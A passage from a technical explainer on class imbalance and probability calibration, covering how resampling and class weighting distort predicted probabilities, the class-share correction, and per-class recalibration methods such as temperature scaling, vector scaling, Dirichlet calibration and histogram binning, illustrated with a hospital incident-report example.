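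With that many features, the classifier can often separate the training cases perfectly even though the two bell curves overlap, partly by fitting chance patterns in the training data. Every training case that would have landed on the wrong side of the boundary, or too close to it, ends up on the correct side at a fixed distance called the margin. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, 4,000 features and a 15% minority, this happened to more than half of the minority cases. New cases are not moved this way, so their totals still overlap. The same pattern appeared in gene-activity data, images and film reviews, with minority shares from 2% to 20%.

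This fitting harms the minority class more because the theory caps the average squared displacement over all training cases, with both classes pooled. The cap rises with the number of features per case. Minority cases are few, so moving most of them adds little to the average. The boundary therefore settles close to the centre of the minority class, and many new minority cases fall on the wrong side. As the minority share approaches zero, the error rate on new minority cases approaches 100% and the error rate on majority cases approaches zero.

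A common fix for class imbalance is to require a wider margin for the minority class. Lyu and colleagues prove that this moves the decision boundary but doesn't change the feature weights, so the ranking of cases stays the same. With the best choice of margin, both classes have the same error rate, which still rises as the minority share falls.

Lyu and colleagues' calibration results all concern classifiers with this repair. In simulations with 100 training cases and 200 features, the calibration error, the Brier score and the distance between predicted and true probabilities all got worse as the minority share fell. The researchers prove this trend for the Brier score, check it numerically for the distance, and show it only by simulation for calibration error.

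The Brier result is the clearest evidence of overfitting. Under the repair, the minority share affects the formula for the score only through the quality of the feature weights, so a worse score means that the classifier learned worse weights. The calibration error also includes an effect of the repair itself. A case on the repaired boundary gets a probability of 50%, but in the paper's formulas the frequency of the minority class among such cases equals the minority share. With a 10% share, only 10% of the cases given a probability of 50% would belong to the minority class, even if the feature weights were perfect.

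Overfitting also makes probabilities too extreme. When a classifier separates its training cases perfectly, further training keeps enlarging the weights, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. The effect was milder in simulations with far fewer features. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) fitted logistic regressions with 3 to 24 features to unaltered data. Standard logistic regression often produced probabilities that were too extreme, and more so with a rarer class, fewer cases or more features.

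The theory covers two classes. Lyu and colleagues saw similar truncation with three classes in simulated and image data, but they only conjecture about the general case.

### What a changed class share does to a probability

Most remedies for imbalance change the class shares in the training data, usually until the classes are equally common. *Undersampling* randomly drops majority cases, *oversampling* randomly repeats minority cases, and *SMOTE* (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial minority cases. *Class weighting* leaves the data alone but counts each minority case several times in the training loss, which changes the effective class shares in the same way.

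Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, analysed how undersampling biases a classifier's probabilities and derived a correction. The underlying formula is older and follows from Bayes' rule. Let π*ₖ* be the share of class *k* where the model will be used, and let *f*ₖ(*x*) be how common the features *x* are among cases of class *k*. The correct probability of class *k* for a case with features *x* is

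$$s_k = \frac{\pi_k f_k(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j f_j(x)}.$$

Now suppose the training data have shares *t*ₖ instead. A model that learns them perfectly reports

$$u_k = \frac{t_k f_k(x)}{\sum_j t_j f_j(x)}.$$

The second equation means that *f*ₖ(*x*) is proportional to *u*ₖ/*t*ₖ. Putting this into the first gives the class-share correction:

$$s_k = \frac{u_k\,\pi_k/t_k}{\sum_j u_j\,\pi_j/t_j}.$$

The correction multiplies each probability by the class's share in deployment divided by its share in training, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

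If a class makes up 1% of real cases but 50% of the training data, a reported probability of 90% for that class corrects to about 8%. Multiplying each probability by the ratio of real share to training share gives 0.90 × 0.01/0.50 = 0.018 for the class and 0.10 × 0.99/0.50 = 0.198 for the rest, and 0.018/(0.018 + 0.198) is about 0.08.

| Reported after training at 50% | Actual frequency at a 1% share |
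|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

With two classes, the correction divides the odds by the same number for every case. In this example, that number is 99, so the correction subtracts 4.60 from every forecast's log-odds. The order of the cases doesn't change, so AUC doesn't either.

With three classes, the most probable class can change. Balanced training amounts to dividing each probability by its class share and rescaling. For the hospital report with probabilities of 0.70 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.10 for C, this gives 0.06, 0.17 and 0.77. The report is now labeled "medication error, 77%", although only one in ten such reports is a medication error.

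Collell and colleagues choose the largest of these numbers to maximise macro recall. The label may therefore be the one the hospital wants, but the 77% is still wrong as a probability.

### Why the correction fails for SMOTE

Because the derivation uses the same *f*ₖ(*x*) in both equations, it assumes that the distribution of features within each class is unchanged by resampling and is the same for the cases in use. Random undersampling and oversampling meet the first condition on average. The second can fail if the kind of medication error changes. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, studies adjustment to a new class share under other assumptions about what has shifted, with credit risk as one application.

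SMOTE breaks the first condition. As Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, the method picks a minority case, picks one of its five nearest minority neighbours, and places a new case at a random point on the straight line between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \quad \lambda \text{ uniform between 0 and 1.}$$

The hospital would need 8,900 artificial medication-error reports to match the 9,000 routine ones. With 100 real error reports and five neighbours for each, the artificial reports would lie on at most 500 line segments, about 18 to a segment. A segment joining a pharmacy error to a ward error would contain reports unlike any that staff have filed.

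The artificial cases also tend to crowd together. If the partner were a random member of the class, the new cases would have only two thirds of the real variance in each feature, because (1 − λ)² + λ² averages 2/3. Using near neighbours reduces the variance less. In either case, the model learns a distorted *f*ₖ(*x*) for the minority class, and changing the class shares afterwards can't correct it.

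### Logistic regression follows the formula closely

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested the effect in 24 simulated settings that varied the number of training cases (2,500 or 5,000), the number of features and the minority share (1%, 10% or 30%). They repeated each setting 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 cases with the natural class shares. Their main measure was the *calibration intercept*, the amount one must add to every log-odds to make the probabilities right on average. It is 0 when no correction is needed and negative when the probabilities are too high.

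Without resampling, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. After undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, they were −4.5 or lower when the minority class made up 1% of the data, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −0.7 or lower at 30%. The class-share correction predicts −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85. Resampling didn't raise AUC systematically, and undersampling often lowered it.

They also used real data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, which were malignant in about 20% of cases. AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every model. The calibration intercept was about 0.05 without resampling and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it, where the predicted value was −1.44.

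With a cut-off of 50%, the models without resampling found only about 30% of the malignant tumours, the kind of result that leads people to resample. Lowering the cut-off to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had much the same effect as resampling. Both raised recall to between 69% and 75% and lowered specificity (the recall of the benign tumours) from 96% to between 74% and 78%. But if doctors had acted on every probability above 30% from the resampled models, the harm from unnecessary treatments would have outweighed the benefit of the cancers found.

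*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* compared corrected and uncorrected models in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The uncorrected models had very poor calibration, and the corrected ones generally did better.

### Flexible models follow it less reliably

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) extended the comparison to support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They simulated 2,000 datasets for each of 18 settings, with minority shares of 2%, 20% and 50%. In every setting, the models without resampling were calibrated at least as well as the resampled ones. The resampled models overestimated the risk.

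Carriero and colleagues then adjusted each model by adding a single constant to its log-odds, as in the two-class correction, except that they estimated the constant from data. This didn't always repair the calibration, so resampling must sometimes do more damage than a change in class shares alone would.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class shares in the training data. The study used ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The median Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method, while AUC changed by 0.01 or less. The table compares some of their calibration intercepts with the value that the class-share correction predicts for balanced training.

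| Outcome, share and model | Predicted | No resampling | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, 11.1%, logistic regression | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, 4.0%, boosted trees | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, 4.6%, boosted trees | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| Survival of sepsis, 92.6%, boosted trees | +2.53 | −0.46 | +2.54 | +2.53 | +2.54 |

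Undersampling comes close to the prediction in all four rows. Oversampling and SMOTE also do so with logistic regression, but with boosted trees they sometimes shift the probabilities far less. This is probably because a flexible model can fit the repeated or artificial cases in small regions of their own, leaving its probabilities elsewhere almost unchanged. Lyu and colleagues likewise note that such methods typically do little when the model can separate the training cases perfectly. Even undersampling doesn't always match the prediction. For weekly episodes of low blood sugar, with a 9.6% share, the predicted intercept is −2.24, but the intercept after undersampling was about −1.0.

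A model can perform badly even when resampling shifts its log-odds less than predicted. After SMOTE, one of the diabetes models had an AUC of 0.73 instead of 0.84, and its probabilities were far too extreme. If a model's log-odds had moved by only half the predicted amount, the full correction would also make its probabilities too low.

### A comparison on five datasets

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared the same remedies on five public two-class datasets, using random forests and boosted trees and repeating every experiment with ten random seeds. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the minority-class probability, with cases grouped by that probability.

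| Training data | ECE | Brier score | AUC | F1, minority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.052 | 0.111 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weighting | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.114 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.839 | 0.555 |

Undersampling has the best F1 in the table and the worst value in every other column. The F1 gain doesn't require a better model. With correct probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1, well below the usual 0.5. Training on balanced data and using a threshold of 0.5 works like training on the original data and using a threshold equal to the minority share, which is closer to the optimum than 0.5 on most of these datasets.

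Class weighting barely changed the calibration. For the random forests, this fits the explanation above, because Liu let each tree grow until every leaf contained training cases from a single class. Such a leaf gives a probability of 0 or 1 regardless of how its cases are weighted.

The average for undersampling depends partly on one extreme dataset with 34 positives among 2,417 cases, where ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Without that dataset, undersampling still roughly doubles mean ECE, from 0.063 to 0.134, on classes with shares of 24% to 35%.

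Liu attributes the extreme value mainly to the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because a balanced random subsample of the same size had an ECE of 0.397. But taking a balanced random subsample is undersampling, which also changes the class share, so this control can't separate the effect of the small training set from the effect of the changed share. The changed share alone could account for the figure. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would predict about 50% for every case, and its ECE on a class with a 1.4% share would be about 0.49.

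Liu also applied the class-share correction to boosted trees trained with SMOTE. ECE did not change significantly (0.090 before, 0.096 after), though on one dataset it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. He hypothesizes that the correction did not help because SMOTE changes the minority features. SMOTE had also added little error for the correction to remove, since the same trees had an ECE of 0.082 without resampling. Recalibration on held-out cases brought that down to 0.026.

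### The case for changing the shares

Some researchers defend rebalancing even though it distorts the probabilities. *A Weighted-Likelihood Framework for Class Imbalance in Bayesian Prediction Models* (Lazic, 2025) argues that cut-offs chosen after training are often unstable, whereas 0.5 is often suitable for a weighted model. In its simulated example, with 100 cases and a 13% minority class, weighting raised recall from 0.15 to 0.69 and F1 from 0.25 to 0.36. Precision fell from 0.67 to 0.24, and the calibration intercept went from 0.07 to −2.00, close to the predicted −1.90.

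His second example classifies 96 drug compounds as having low, medium or high liver toxicity. The most toxic class makes up 24% of them. Weighting raised that class's recall from 0.22 to 0.52 and lowered its precision from 0.50 to 0.44, while overall accuracy stayed at 0.70. This trade-off is reasonable if people will use only the hard label and missing a toxic compound is worse than a false alarm.

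A cut-off equal to the class share would also avoid the instability, because it needs no tuning. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that this cut-off gave a similar balance of recall and specificity without distorting the probabilities. They conclude that resampling followed by recalibration is worth the effort only if it improves discrimination.

Resampling can raise AUC while worsening the Brier score. Andersen and colleagues used more than 3.6 million readings to predict low blood sugar in intensive care, and undersampling raised AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. A case study, *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance*, reports higher AUC and precision for most algorithms and lower Brier scores, along with overestimated positives. Lower Brier scores are surprising in a model with inflated probabilities, but they would appear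 if the test cases had been rebalanced, which happens whenever people resample a dataset before splitting it.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also conclude that imbalance is not a problem in itself. This seems to contradict the theory of overfitting, but their models had at most 24 features and thousands of training cases, whereas Lyu and colleagues study models with about as many features as cases. A hospital that fits a model with ten features to data with 100 medication errors is closer to the first situation, and one that uses thousands of word counts as features is closer to the second.

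### Too low or too high?

Papers on imbalance disagree about whether probabilities for the minority class are too low or too high, mostly because they average over different cases and only some of them change the class proportions.

| Source | Minority probabilities | Cases averaged over | Class shares in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and Dahabreh | too low | true minority cases | natural |
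| Lazic, unweighted model | too low | true minority cases | natural |
| Lazic, weighted model | too high | all predictions | balanced |
| Van den Goorbergh and colleagues | too high | all predictions | balanced |
| Carriero and colleagues | too high | all predictions | balanced |
| Andersen and colleagues | mostly too high | all predictions | balanced |

In the sepsis row of the earlier table, the probability of death, the minority outcome, was too high, as in the other three rows. The row looks like an exception because its "yes" outcome was survival, the majority class, whose probabilities were too low.

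Wallace and Dahabreh found that undersampling improved the Brier score on minority cases, but van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that this shows only that the predicted probabilities for those cases moved closer to 1. In Lazic's example, weighting likewise improved the balanced Brier score (here the mean of the two classes' scores) from 0.28 to 0.17, but the ordinary score worsened from 0.09 to 0.18.

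Both verdicts can come from a single model. The hospital's calibrated forecasts for C are 60% on the 50 reports labelled C and 0.7% on the others. If staff retrained the model on data that was half medication errors, and it learned equally well, the forecasts would become 99.3% and 41.2%.

| Training share of C | Average on the 100 medication errors | Average on all 10,000 reports | Balanced Brier (mean) | Ordinary Brier |
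|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 1% | 0.369 | 0.0082 |
| 50% | 59% | 42% | 0.207 | 0.172 |

After resampling, the predicted probabilities across all the reports add up to about 4,150 medication errors, although there are only 100. Someone who looks only at the true medication errors may instead conclude that resampling corrected an underestimate, because their average probability rises from 18% to 59%. A 50% cut-off would flag the same 50 reports before and after resampling, so recall, precision and F1 for C would not change.

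The decisions would change at other cut-offs. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, staff should open every report with a forecast above 10%. With the retrained model, they would open all 10,000, for a loss of 9,900 instead of 650. Dividing the retrained model's odds by 99 brings the forecasts back to 60% and 0.7%.

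## Methods for recalibrating each class

When a model's probabilities are wrong only because the class shares were changed for training, the class-share correction can repair them using only the original and changed shares. Other errors need a recalibration method, which uses labelled cases held out from training to fit a function that brings the model's probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. These methods differ mainly in how many parameters they fit for each class, and so in how many cases of a rare class they need.

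### One temperature for every class

The last step of most neural classifiers turns one raw score per class, called a *logit*, into probabilities that add up to 1. With logits *z*ₖ and a temperature *T*, temperature scaling gives

$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 makes the predicted probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them less even, but neither changes the predicted class. The developer picks the *T* with the lowest log loss on the held-out cases. If a model outputs only probabilities, the developer can use their logarithms in place of the logits.

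Temperature scaling can't improve the constant-95% model. Suppose again that the model gives 2.5% to each of the two classes it does not predict. Any temperature gives all 10,000 reports the same confidence, and log loss is lowest when that confidence equals the overall accuracy of 95%. The best temperature is therefore 1, which leaves the model unchanged, with confidence slightly too low for A and 35 points too high for C. A temperature of 3.31 would lower the confidence for C to the correct 60%, but it would also give 60% to the 9,290 reports labelled A, where the model is right 96% of the time.

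One remedy is to fit a separate temperature for each predicted class, here 0.95 for A, 1.51 for B and 3.31 for C. This corrects the confidence for all three classes, but not the probabilities of the classes that the model did not predict. A temperature keeps equal probabilities equal, so a report labelled A gets 2.0% for both B and C, although 3.6% of such reports are equipment faults (B) and only 0.5% are medication errors (C).

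### A correction for each class's probability

*Vector scaling* replaces each class's logit *z*ₖ with *v*ₖ*z*ₖ + *b*ₖ, where the weight *v*ₖ and bias *b*ₖ are specific to that class. The class-share correction is the special case in which every weight is 1 and each bias is the logarithm of the ratio of the class's real share to its training share.

In the hospital example, vector scaling corrects nearly all of the miscalibration. At the minimum of the log loss, the fitted probabilities for each class add up to the number of true cases of that class. The original model gives each class a probability of either 95% or 2.5%, and because vector scaling fits a weight as well as a bias for each class, the totals also match within each of these two groups. Reports predicted as C therefore get a 60% probability of C, and the probabilities of C over all reports add up to 100.

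*One-vs-rest* recalibration fits each class on its own:

1. For class *k*, fit a function from the model's probability for *k* to the frequency of *k* among the held-out cases. The function can come from isotonic regression or from *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped logistic curve with a slope and an intercept.
2. Repeat this for every class, and apply all the functions to each new case.
3. Divide the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

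The division in step 3 can undo much of the recalibration. For a report labelled C, the three functions return 12.7% for A, 3.6% for B and the correct 60% for C, which add up to 76.3%. Dividing by that sum raises C to 78.6%. The figures for A and B are too low because each function uses only its own class's probability. The function for A returns 12.7% because that is the share of routine reports among all 710 that the model did not label A, most of which it labelled B. Among the 50 labelled C, the share is 20%.

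The table compares the methods when they are fitted to all 10,000 reports. It shows which errors each method can correct, but not how well the corrections would hold on new reports.

| Method | Confidence in A | Confidence in B | Confidence in C | Medication errors implied by the probabilities for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 95.9% | 84.8% | 60.0% | 100 |
| None, or one temperature | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 296 |
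| One temperature per predicted class | 95.9% | 84.8% | 60.0% | 270 |
| Vector scaling | 95.9% | 84.8% | 60.0% | 100 |
| One-vs-rest, before rescaling | 95.9% | 84.8% | 60.0% | 100 |
| One-vs-rest, after rescaling | 95.7% | 86.4% | 78.6% | 109 |

Gupta and Ramdas observed that rescaling worsened calibration in the one-vs-rest histogram binning that Resin later reanalysed. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, binning reduced the class-wise error from 0.0022 to 0.0016 without rescaling but raised it to 0.0023 with rescaling. However, binning without rescaling also removed most of the model's discrimination.

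### Corrections that depend on other classes

*Dirichlet calibration* lets the probability of one class influence the correction for another. It takes the logarithms of all *K* probabilities, multiplies them by a *K* × *K* matrix *W*, adds a bias for each class and turns the results back into probabilities:

$$\mathbf{s}' = \text{softmax}(W \ln \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b})$$

Kull and colleagues derive this form by assuming that the outputs for the true members of each class follow a Dirichlet distribution, which describes sets of probabilities that add up to 1. It can be fitted by logistic regression on the log-probabilities. In the hospital, its 12 numbers are enough to reproduce every column of the confusion matrix, including the 3.6% and 0.5% for reports labelled A.

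The off-diagonal entries of *W* correct confusions between particular pairs of classes. For a network that reads house numbers, the fitted matrix raised the probability of a 2 whenever the network gave a high probability to an 8, so 26 fewer 2s got the label 8. Unlike temperature scaling, Dirichlet calibration can therefore change the hard labels, which can raise or lower accuracy.

This flexibility requires many more parameters as the number of classes grows:

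| Method | Numbers to fit | 3 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One temperature per predicted class | *K* | 3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Vector scaling, one-vs-rest Platt scaling | 2*K* | 6 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Dirichlet calibration | *K*² + *K* | 12 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Isotonic regression and histogram binning have no fixed count, because the number of steps or bins can grow with the data.

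On CIFAR-100, Kull and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out images to fit 10,100 parameters, so they used *regularisation*, which adds a penalty to the loss when the fitted parameters stray from a simple default. Dirichlet calibration reduced the class-wise error of a ResNet-110 by 14% with an ordinary penalty on all the parameters, and by 55% with a penalty only on the biases and off-diagonal entries, which leaves each class's own weight unpenalised. Vector scaling reduced it by 53% and temperature scaling by 52%, so the extra parameters helped very little on these equally common classes.

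Dirichlet calibration did better on smaller problems. Kull and colleagues compared eight recalibration methods on 21 datasets with 11 kinds of classifier, using a statistical test of class-wise calibration. Dirichlet calibration with the ordinary penalty passed more than 70% of the tests and had the best average rank.

Other researchers have had trouble with the method when there are many classes. In Gupta and Ramdas's experiments on CIFAR-100, it raised the top-label error of a ResNet-50 from 0.118 to 0.322. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that it was sensitive to tuning, sometimes diverged, and usually did not do much better than vector scaling. For a problem like the hospital's, with 12 numbers to fit, the main difficulty is the small number of medication errors.

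### Histogram binning of one predicted class

Top-label histogram binning corrects only the confidence, separately for each predicted class. Gupta and Ramdas fix the number of cases per bin, *m*, instead of the number of bins:

1. Take the held-out cases that the classifier labels *k*, and count them. Call the count *L*ₖ.
2. Sort them by confidence and divide them into *L*ₖ/*m* bins of equal size, rounding the number of bins down.
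3. Replace the confidence in each bin with the fraction of its cases that truly belong to *k*.
4. Repeat for every class. A new case gets the value of the bin that matches its label and its original confidence.

With *m* = 50, the hospital's 50 reports labelled C form a single bin. Since 30 of them are medication errors, every future report labelled C gets a confidence of 60%. The hard labels don't change, so accuracy and F1 stay the same. The method gives no probability for C on the other 9,950 reports, which include 70 medication errors. It also removes any differences in confidence among the reports labelled C, including any that were justified. With 49 reports there would be no bin, and the hospital would have to use smaller bins.

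The guarantee described earlier limits the expected top-label error to about 0.10 when *m* is 50. It holds for any classifier, provided that the held-out and future cases come from the same distribution and every class has at least *m* held-out predictions.

This limit applies to the average over all predictions, of which C supplies one in 200. Gupta and Ramdas also prove a limit that holds for every class and every bin at once, with probability 1 − α over the choice of *n* held-out cases:

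$$\text{error in every bin} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/(m\alpha))}{2(m-1)}}$$

With 10,000 reports, bins of 50 and α = 0.10, the bound is 0.29. The hospital can therefore be 90% sure that its 60% for C and the values in all the other bins are within 29 percentage points of the truth. The bound is conservative because it covers about 200 bins at once and any true frequency. In C's bin alone, chance would shift the estimate by 5.5 points on average.

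Gupta and Ramdas suggest using 50 to 150 cases per bin. On CIFAR-10, the maximum top-label calibration error of a ResNet-50 was 0.315 before recalibration, 0.305 after temperature scaling and 0.107 after top-label binning. Each class had several hundred held-out predictions, which avoided the shortage of cases that hurt top-label binning on CIFAR-100.

### When a class has too few cases

The hospital has even less data for fitting a correction than in the examples so far, because it can't check the correction on the same reports. If it splits the 10,000 in half, each half has about 25 reports labelled C. In problems with many classes, the shortage affects every class. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* gives the example of ImageNet, where 25,000 held-out images include only 25 of each class.

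Regularisation limits overfitting, but it can also leave a rare class uncorrected. Reducing C's confidence from 95% to 60% lowers the total log loss of the constant-95% model from 2,332 to 2,304, or 1.2%. That is only about 0.003 per report, so a strong penalty can outweigh the benefit. C also has little influence on the strength of the penalty, because the developer usually chooses it by overall log loss.

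Another method is to share one correction among classes of similar frequency, as Kranzlein and colleagues did for word tags. In the hospital example, 590 of the 710 predictions of B and C are right, so both classes would get a confidence of 83.1%. That is 2 points too low for B and 23 points too high for C. The shared estimate varies less than one from C's 50 reports alone, but that separate estimate would be off by only 5.5 points on average, so sharing is worse here.

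Suppose instead that 80% of the predictions of C had been right. The shared confidence would be 84.5%, which is 4.5 points too high. A separate estimate from 50 reports would also be off by about 4.5 points on average, and one from fewer reports would be off by more. Sharing therefore helps when the classes differ by less than the chance error in the smaller class's estimate. Similar frequency is only a rough guide to whether sharing will help, since a model can be overconfident on one rare class and underconfident on another.

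*I-Max*, a method by Patel and colleagues, uses a single set of bins for all classes. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* describes it as one function that the user applies to each class's probability. On ImageNet, the merged data contain 25,000 "yes" cases instead of 25 per class. However, every class then gets the same correction, and the most probable class can change.

### Asking only whether the prediction is right

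*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* proposes pooling the held-out predictions from all classes, marking each as right or wrong, and fitting any binary calibration method to the pairs of confidence and outcome. On ImageNet, a classifier with 80% accuracy then provides 20,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for a single function, whereas fitting a separate function for each of the 1,000 classes would leave each with only 25 positive examples. The predicted classes don't change because the function adjusts only the confidence.

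Recasting calibration as a yes/no question, whether the prediction is correct, also changes the loss used to fit temperature scaling. Ordinary log loss depends only on the probability of the true class, so it lowers confidence in a wrong prediction only indirectly, by raising the true class's probability. The yes/no loss penalises that confidence, *s*, directly, by −ln(1 − *s*).

For a group of ResNet networks on ImageNet, overall ECE averaged 15.3 percentage points before recalibration. Histogram binning reduced it to 7.5 points in the usual one-vs-rest form and to 0.55 points in the yes/no form. With temperature scaling, switching to the yes/no loss reduced it from 2.7 to 1.9 points. With vector scaling, the yes/no loss and a penalty on weights far from 1 together reduced it from 2.8 to 1.7 points.

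All of these figures pool the classes, and the paper states that the approach is unlikely to improve class-wise calibration. The approach would change nothing in the hospital, because the constant-95% model's confidence already matches its overall accuracy.

Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022), in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*, measured what is lost by using the merged question. They trained a random forest on artificial data with five classes of unequal size, and used 30,000 further cases for recalibration and testing. They compared ordinary versions of several methods with three variants: the merged question, a separate fit for each predicted class, and the merged question asked separately for each predicted class. The table shows the change in error relative to the ordinary version. *Beta calibration* fits a curve derived from the beta distribution.

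| Method | Error measured | Merged question | Separate fit for each predicted class | Merged question, separately for each predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta calibration | overall ECE | −40% | −52% | −50% |
| Isotonic regression | overall ECE | −50% | −25% | −52% |
| Histogram binning | overall ECE | −42% | −19% | −33% |
| Beta calibration | class-wise | +29% | −22% | −5% |
| Isotonic regression | class-wise | +26% | −14% | −12% |
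| Histogram binning | class-wise | +32% | −15% | −12% |

The merged question improved overall ECE but worsened class-wise error for all three methods. By overall ECE alone, it also beat a separate fit for isotonic regression and histogram binning. Class-wise error rises partly because the merged question does not determine the probabilities of the classes that the model did not predict. Panchenko and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among those classes, which in the hospital would overstate the risk of a medication error on reports labelled A.

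Fitting each predicted class separately lowered both errors in all six rows. The experiment provides little evidence about very rare classes, though, because the smallest class made up about 10% of the data. Panchenko and colleagues also found that separate fits helped only marginally when the classes were equally common.

### A temperature that depends on rank

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, let the temperature vary with a prediction's rank among the held-out confidences. If *q* is the fraction of held-out predictions with no higher confidence, the temperature is

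$$T = a(1 - q) + b.$$

Minimising log loss gives the positive parameters *a* and *b*. The least confident predictions get the highest temperature, and the predicted classes stay the same. Chakraborty and colleagues observed that on imbalanced data, the gap between confidence and accuracy was widest at medium confidence. A single temperature can't target one part of the confidence range.

They tested the method on versions of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 10 or 100 times as many training images as the smallest. The table gives overall ECE in percentage points for a ResNet-50.

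| Recalibration | Largest class 10 times the smallest | Largest class 100 times the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 48.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 19.2 | 44.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| Rank-dependent temperature | 3.8 | 5.1 |

These reductions are large, but they don't show which classes improved. The method doesn't use the predicted class, so predictions with the same confidence get the same correction whatever their class. In the constant-95% model, all reported confidences have the same rank, so this method also leaves the 35-point error in place.

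Temperature scaling probably helped so little here because the held-out data were also skewed, and a temperature fitted mostly to common classes is wrong for a balanced test set. It is less clear why a second parameter fitted to the same skewed data removes most of the error. The results on a long-tailed version of ImageNet should also be checked, because for four of the five networks the errors listed before recalibration are identical to those for ordinary ImageNet.

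Chakraborty and colleagues also tried more flexible versions that replace the straight line with up to ten segments. On the more skewed CIFAR-100 data, the overall ECE of another network rose from 8.4 to 8.8 points as they added segments. They attribute this to overfitting where the held-out data are sparse, the same problem that limits separate corrections for rare classes.

### Class-specific calibration without labels in use

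Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, use class-specific corrections in MOVAL, a tool that estimates how well a model performs on new, unlabelled data. If the model's confidences are right on average, their mean over the new cases estimates its accuracy.

Suppose that next month the hospital's classifier labels 9,000 reports A, 500 B and 500 C. The constant-95% model again gives an estimated accuracy of 95%. The corrected confidences of 95.9%, 84.8% and 60% give 93.6%, which is lower because more reports now receive the less reliable labels B and C. This estimate is right only if each label remains as reliable as before.

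MOVAL sets a temperature for each predicted class so that the average confidence of validation cases assigned to that class equals the fraction of them that are correct. It can also use a class-specific threshold, set so that the share of cases above it equals that fraction. Estimating F1 and other per-class scores also requires the probabilities of the other classes, so MOVAL divides the remaining probability equally among them and tunes each class's correction to match the chosen score. A correction tuned to match F1 may not give calibrated confidences.

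Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with skewed training data and on skin-lesion images, with 197 kinds of change between the validation and test images. For this comparison, they measured the gap between the estimated and real scores in percentage points and did not use ECE.

| Score estimated | Error with one correction for all classes | Error with class-specific corrections |
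|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| F1 | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| Recall | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Precision | 31.2 | 27.0 |

The errors for F1, recall and precision are averages over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The improvement is clearest for F1 and recall. Precision estimates were still off by 27 points on average, and Li and colleagues advise treating them only as a rough guide when a class is extremely rare or its share has changed.

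After ordinary temperature scaling on the skewed CIFAR-10 data, predictions of common classes were overconfident and predictions of rare ones underconfident. The hospital's classifier errs in the opposite direction, probably because of a difference in class shares. The CIFAR validation and test images were divided equally among the classes, so classes that were rare in training made up a larger share of the test images, and their predicted probabilities were too low. A developer therefore has to check the direction of the error for a rare class on data with the class shares expected in use.

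MOVAL can fit a correction only for classes that have both a true case and a prediction in the validation data. For small classes, it can share one correction among classes with similar numbers of predictions.

### Changing the training instead

Training-time methods try to prevent miscalibration by changing the loss, so they can't help with a model that is already trained. *Label smoothing*, for instance, trains the model towards a target such as 90% for the true class and spreads the rest over the other classes. It applies the same amount of smoothing to every class.

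In *Class Adaptive Network Calibration*, Liu, Rony and colleagues add a penalty to the loss when a class's logit trails the highest logit by more than a set margin, and they weight this penalty separately for each class. The ratio of two probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their logits, so a margin of 5 would allow the top class to be about 148 times as probable as another before the penalty starts. After each pass through the training data, the method updates the weights using separate validation data, increasing the weight for classes whose logits trail too far.

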